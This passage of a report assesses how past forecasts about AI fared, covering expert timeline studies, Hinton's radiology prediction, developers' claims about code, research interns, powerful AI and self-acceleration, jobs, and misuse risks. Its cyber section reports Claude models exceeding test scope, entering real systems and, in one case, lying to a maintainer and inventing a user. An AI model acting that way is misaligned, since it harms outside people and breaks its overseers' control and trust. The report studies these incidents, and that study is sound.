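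The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years or more. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts were not visibly better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They thought this was to be expected, because forecasters learn from prompt feedback and human-level AI had never arrived. They also tested a popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

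Four years later, Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise, but it had one for the method behind each prediction. One of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on expert intuition without giving reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

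Several people, including Good, therefore appeared once as experts and once as non-experts. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the collection, with 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added a few that the original had missed. It then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The table combines AI Impacts' median dates with shares that Armstrong calculated after Grace found the error.

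| Group | Median date in forecasts since 2000 | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | About 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six others among the recent forecasters. Still, the differences are large and contradict the original finding that experts and non-experts predict alike. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers two explanations: the optimistic groups may know something the rest do not, or optimists may be more likely to enter the field. After the correction, every group except "everyone else" still tended to predict AI in a decade or two.

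AI Impacts also rejected the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980 three people had predicted AI in 10, 30 and 50 years. By 2012 the first two predictions would have failed, but the third could still come true. A list of failures will always contain too many short forecasts, so the fact that it resembles the whole collection does not show that new forecasts repeat old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares forecasts from before and after 2000 and finds them much alike. But the six made before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times (½⁶). Michie's survey, from the same period, was far less optimistic.

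That contrast probably reflects who chooses to publish a forecast. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the dates in the surveys were about a decade later on average. People with an exciting opinion are more likely to publish it, so a reader who relies on published forecasts will think the field is more optimistic than it is.

Most of the 95 dates have not yet arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, close to what the AGI researchers had predicted. This agreement counts in the researchers' favour, but the markets and models are only forecasts too.

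### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more scans than any doctor would ever see. Counting from November 2016, when a video of the remark appeared, the five years ended in 2021 and the ten in November 2026.

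Hinton had combined a capability forecast, that AI would read scans better than doctors, with an effect forecast, that hospitals would therefore need no new radiologists. The capability forecast came true early for some tasks. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women gave better evidence because it took place in ordinary practice. According to its 2023 results, radiologists working with AI found about 20% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial showed AI's value as an assistant but did not test it as a replacement.

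Reading any kind of scan for any disease is much harder. In 2025 researchers in India tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Within months a newer model from Google scored 51%, ahead of the trainees. Models have improved considerably since, so the gap with qualified radiologists may have narrowed further. Hinton was roughly right about the direction and about many single tasks, but five years was far too short for the whole range of scans.

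Hinton's forecast of AI's effect on radiologists was clearly wrong. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Average pay had reached about $520,000, roughly 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, told *The New York Times* that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's 2016 remark, to more than 400. Hospitals were ordering more scans, and radiologists also spend much of their time advising other doctors, performing procedures and talking to patients. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would have made a serious shortage worse, because a specialist takes years to train.

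Hinton, who now also warns that AI could take control from people, told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most scans together. This reasonably corrects his forecast of what AI could do, but it does not justify his advice, which made sense only if reading images was nearly a radiologist's whole job.

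Some radiologists had forecast AI's effect on their field better than Hinton did. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford argued in 2019 that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used it would replace those who did not. He had a professional interest in that answer, and his forecast was less risky than Hinton's because it gave no date. But he had spent his career as a radiologist, while Hinton knew mainly the part of the job that resembled his own research.

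## What AI developers forecast about capabilities and jobs

Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Since 2024, the heads of frontier developers have often forecast only a year or two ahead, so the dates for several of their forecasts have already passed. jessicata, a blogger who collects and grades AI forecasts every year, found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. That is partly because of a bias towards exciting opinions, which also affects older published forecasts.

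Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested two of Anthropic's forecasts in the autumn of 2025, one in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and the other in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Another check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

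The table gives the position in early December 2026. Quotation marks show a forecaster's exact words.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false | jessicata |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |
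| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False for code that programmers keep | Redwood Research, jessicata |
| March 2025 | Amodei | In twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic itself |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet | Greenblatt proposes July 2027 |
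| April 2025 | Authors of *AI 2027* | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI | None | Events running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace | The authors |
| 2025 | Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met, on METR's measure | METR |
| 2025 | OpenAI | AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Far exceeded | Mathematicians and proof-checking software |
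| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "plausible" that OpenAI has "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI itself |
| October 2025 | Altman | "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due | None yet |

The table is not a random sample, and several verdicts depend on how the judge defines words like "code" or "intern".

### Ninety per cent of the code

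Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his forecast about code in an interview and did not say whose code he meant. Greenblatt took him to mean Anthropic's own, which he considered the charitable reading. (A commenter on jessicata's list wasn't sure it was, because companies that write routine software might use AI for an even larger share.)

Whether the forecast had come true still depended on what counted as code. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. A few teams had reached 90%. If he included scripts that people run once and discard, the company's total was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He judged the forecast false because people don't usually count throwaway scripts when they ask how much code a programmer has written.

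Amodei disagreed, telling Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams", but journalists repeated the first version. Greenblatt was less troubled by the error than by Amodei's failure to admit it clearly. Edison, like Amodei, had been generous in judging his own predictions, in his case about the phonograph.

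Greenblatt inferred from "three to six months" that Amodei gave the event roughly a 65% chance of happening within six months. On the simple Brier score, where lower is better, a 65% forecast that fails scores 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Greenblatt himself expected the event to take 9 to 15 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, 14 months after the forecast. The true share was probably higher, since the company can't trace every line to its author and other software wrote some of the rest.

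Amodei was therefore wrong about the date by a factor of two or three. But Claude's share had been in the low single digits until February 2025, and few outsiders would have expected it to pass 80% by the following spring. Simon's chess forecast was off by a factor of four, or thirty years.

The share of code is also a weaker measure of productivity than it seems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that eight times the code doesn't necessarily mean eight times the research. If an engineer spends half her time coding and the coding becomes eight times faster, her old workload takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the time, so she gets through about 1.8 times as much work. Even if coding took no time,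 she could at most double her output, because meetings, planning and checking would take as long as before.

### An intern by September

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's two research goals in a livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal, creating an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

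In March, Heaven (2026) had already reported the standard of a few days in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, so OpenAI did not invent this definition to fit the result. But that report came five months after Altman's forecast, and OpenAI did all the measuring itself.

The most quoted figure from OpenAI is that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, whether the agent succeeds or fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

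OpenAI's data on completed tasks are better evidence. An AI classifier sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Yet more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer. OpenAI's verdict will therefore convince someone who expects to supervise an intern, but probably not someone who expects an intern to finish a three-day project alone.

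The goal for March 2028 is vaguer. Altman spoke of a "legitimate" researcher, and OpenAI now describes a system that works under human supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Nobody has published a test for it. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". He also said that the company plans its work around them, so they are partly targets, like the chip industry's roadmaps. OpenAI can spend money to reach a target, but it can also slow its own progress, as it did in the summer of 2026 when it paused part of its training for two weeks on safety grounds.

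### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has stated its best-known forecast with varying confidence. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But in a blog post about that submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, where he had been more cautious.

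Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would be able to do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Greenblatt turned the description into three abilities that people could check:

- AI can carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help.
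- In most scientific fields, AI can do nearly all the research at a given company or laboratory that people could do remotely.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar work that people could do remotely.

Greenblatt proposed counting Anthropic's forecast as wrong if AI clearly lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027, and he gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. Anthropic's Brier score will therefore be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

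Another commenter on jessicata's list read the forecast less strictly, as requiring AI to match what a Nobel laureate can do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, but not to make discoveries that take years. That would be much easier to achieve. Anthropic has not said which reading is right.

Amodei's forecast date for powerful AI seems to have slipped by most of a year between March 2025 and June 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from January 2026, he put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, according to *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that it was likely if progress from more computing power continued "for only a year or two longer". Taking the middle of each range, he put it about 22 months away in March 2025 and about 18 months away in June 2026. The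 comparison is rough because he worded the statements differently.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. If developers follow his advice, powerful AI may arrive later than he forecast partly because of his warning, which will make his forecast harder to judge. He also said that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. This is surprising because his published dates have tended to be too early.

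### Greenblatt's own expectations

Greenblatt also published what he expected to happen by the end of 2026. For comparison, he worked out what would have to happen if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, by compressing the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length.

| Measure | Greenblatt's expectation for the end of 2026 | Needed for powerful AI in March 2027 | Evidence so far |
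|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 50% success | About 16 hours | Far more than the trend implied | At least 16 hours by June 2026 |
| Speed-up of research engineers | About 1.75 times | 5 times by September, full automation by December | Anthropic's researchers estimated 4 times in March, probably too high |
| Engineering tasks that AI usually completes alone | Nearly a day | Many months by September | At OpenAI, under half of 4–8 hour research tasks succeeded unaided |

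Progress on METR's test was faster than Greenblatt expected. He had extended METR's trend in a straight line, much as Moore did with chips, but the model Claude Mythos Preview reached his figure at least six months early. METR reported the model's result only as "at least" 16 hours because it was running out of tasks long enough to test it. Greenblatt had also thought that models would probably take another year or more to saturate coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software bugs. About seven months later, Anthropic reported that models had saturated SWE-bench.

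How much AI has sped up engineers is harder to judge. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, since developers often overestimate how much AI helps them. By the summer, Greenblatt privately estimated that AI had sped up all AI research work 1.7 times, including the parts it helps with least, so the speed-up for engineering alone was probably already above the 1.75 times he had expected by December.

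His caution looks better justified for work done without human help. The OpenAI figure in the table is derived from the company's report that more than half of the successful tasks had needed an intervention. Anthropic reports a better result for May, when Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks without corrections, but another copy of Claude judged the results. The timeline to powerful AI required research engineering to be completely automated by December, and neither company has done that.

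Greenblatt also expected AI company revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027, but did not make clear whether he meant one company or all of them combined. OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). His forecast therefore looks safe only if he meant combined revenue.

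In a later comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, someone who appears to be Greenblatt wrote that he now expected faster progress and more acceleration from AI than before.

### Mathematics

Greenblatt set no milestone for mathematics, but Amodei's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, and AI has now done this on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians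 had worked on for decades.

OpenAI had therefore been much too cautious in 2025, when it expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Bolder forecasters expected progress too soon. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but the Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so his forecast was less than a year early.

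These results do not show that powerful AI has arrived. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so developers can train models on mathematics and use software to grade the answers. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that large gaps remained between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. Most scientific and office work requires some of that judgment.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

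Anthropic's forecast date for powerful AI depends heavily on whether AI can speed up the research that improves it. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that until recently almost all the evidence on this came from the developers. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

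METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

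If METR's central estimate is right, AI's help alone has made AI progress about 80% faster. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Yet in March the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was a gain of only about four times, which the company thought somewhat high. Either AI helps research in more ways than Greenblatt allowed for, or METR's central estimate is too high.

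Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which includes a doubling of pace that AI has plausibly caused. In documents for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR, where Cotra works, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra took no part in that review.

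Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It credited its unusually strong Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become more useful in the weeks between, or he may have used the term loosely. The October statement deserves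 more weight for the period it covers because it included measurements.

On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Ordinary scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. So something has changed at OpenAI, but the record does not show whether AI or human researchers found the improvements, or how much more useful the models became.

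### Two forecasts by former insiders

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. Developers were increasing computing power by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year, and better algorithms made training more effective by a similar factor, for a combined gain of about ten times a year. Extending these trends, he argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

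The growth rates have roughly held, and spending on AI has risen even faster than he projected. Models now do much of an AI engineer's coding, though not the whole job, and his deadline is still a year away.

He wrongly expected models that anyone can download to fall behind as American companies kept their methods secret. The best Chinese open models trailed by only about three to six months in mid-2026. This matters because he wanted the government to protect those secrets to preserve an American lead. It is too early to judge his forecasts that the government would set up its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that AI would then improve explosively.

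*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Newspapers often treated this as a firm date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI, and that they were never confident of it. A forecaster can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year and still believe it will probably come later, because the probabilities of all the later years add up.

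AI Futures Project has kept checking its scenario against events. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The next update put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which measures were included. At 75%, developments that take nine months in the scenario take twelve in reality. Continuing at that pace would bring an "automated coder" in mid-2027. The project defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

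Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors also listed some clear misses in AI 2027. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, which has not happened. The public pays less attention to AI than they expected, at least in the survey they chose to measure it. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, too, was more accurate about what AI could do than about politics.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reached a different conclusion from METR's study of Anthropic. He wrote that a doubling of pace put reality several months ahead of the scenario. He considered only the speed of AI research, whereas the earlier estimate averaged many measures and was made before METR published its own. Even so, careful readers assessing the same scenario in the same year can disagree about whether reality is ahead of it or behind it.

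### Jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Later reports often leave out "entry-level", which makes the forecast much more extreme. The next month Altman said on his brother's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", though he also expected people to find new things to do.

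On 26 May 2026 Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about the economic effects of AI. He had expected it to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes this as a reversal. Altman conceded less than a reversal, because he was talking about the effect so far and added that the danger might still come. But he did volunteer that he had been wrong, which Amodei had not done about his code forecast.

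In January 2026, Amodei repeated his warning about white-collar jobs and forecast that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By May he was stressing another possibility, though he did not say that he had been wrong. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive.

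Whether that saves their jobs depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers want ten times as much, employment stays the same. If customers want only four times as much, employers need 60% fewer workers. Optimists point to the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Radiology has followed this pattern so far, since hospitals ordered more scans as AI spread. Demand for payroll processing or contract review may grow much less, so Amodei's arithmetic is compatible with both his warning and his reassurance.

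Other technology leaders disagree with both men. Rogelberg quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as expecting AI to be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as expecting no effect on the number of jobs. Both could turn out to be right, because Suleyman is forecasting what AI will be able to do, while Huang is forecasting its effect on employment.

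The employment figures support Altman's admission. By May 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change in the mix of occupations or in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stay unemployed. Technology companies laid off more than 115,000 people in the first five months of 2026, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025, and some of them blamed AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month across the American economy. Some companies may also blame AI rather than admit that they hired too many people. Goldman did find AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that data centre construction employed 319,000 more people than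 the earlier trend implied.

The labour market has weakened in other ways. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) describes stalled hiring, which hurts people looking for their first job even without layoffs. Unemployment was 4.0% that month. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true, but unemployment would have to rise to two and a half times that rate to reach the lower end of his range.

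## What AI developers forecast about danger

Amodei's warning about jobs covers the period up to 2030, but some of the developers' warnings about danger are old enough to check. OpenAI warned about the misuse of its writing software in 2019, about elections in 2023 and about cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026. In each case, what a model can do in a test is separate from any harm people have done with it.

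### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

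Outsiders disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that perhaps people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

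In May OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full model with a "staged release" of progressively larger versions, a cautious start like the one at Asilomar. The February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the risks.

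By August, the partners had found that people could consider GPT-2's writing as credible as articles in *The New York Times*. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 probably doesn't explain why the model did so little harm. Two students at Brown University published their own full-size copy that August, and after November anyone could download the original, but no wave of fake news followed. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic, so propagandists probably got better results by hiring writers.

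All four kinds of misuse that OpenAI had named did occur, but about four years after its warning and with stronger models than the one it had warned about. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 unreliable sites written mostly by AI in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none had attracted much of an audience. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received messages written entirely by AI, 54% clicked, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Unlike the news sites and influence campaigns, this experiment was a test of ability rather than a case of actual misuse.

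### Elections and persuasion

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that one of his greatest concerns was AI's ability to manipulate and persuade, including through "one-on-one interactive disinformation". He pointed out that an election was due the next year. He gave no probability and did not say how large the effect might be.

Studies of the 2024 elections found much less damage than many people had feared. Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no clear sign that any of this content had changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the cases were not meant to deceive. They argued that most of the others would have been cheap to make without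 AI.

Precautions may have helped slightly. ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the vote. But other image generators had far fewer restrictions and did not produce a decisive wave of fakes either.

These studies mainly counted material that spread in public, but Altman had also warned about private conversations, which leave researchers few traces. Experiments are more informative about those. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. When the chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy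 whenever the subject came up, eight weeks of use moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

Altman was therefore right about AI's ability to persuade. But a campaign using it openly would have to get large numbers of voters to argue with a chatbot, and the covert method barely worked. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion has changed the result of an election.

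### Cyberattacks

In December 2025 OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach "High" cyber ability, the lower of two danger levels in its safety framework. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the upper level, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

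The best independent check comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the best defensive practices. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that this one had "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The table gives the results that Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

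| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the institute as caught off guard. OpenAI had forecast better than the outside examiners, whose job is to build such tests, but it had the advantage of working with its models before AISI saw them.

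The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An earlier outside test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

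Actual harm is harder to measure. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), more than 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws seems to have roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures do not show how many of the attackers used AI or how much damage they did.

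In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them.

Safety testing also caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet. AISI then had similar trouble in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one case, an agent lied to a software maintainer and invented another user to back up its story.

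Developers' warnings about AI models' cyber abilities have been accurate, and sometimes ahead of expert opinion. The recorded harm so far is real but much smaller than these abilities would allow, perhaps partly because developers restrict what the public versions will do.

### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

Developers also forecast that some harms are unlikely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", covering models up to 15 July.

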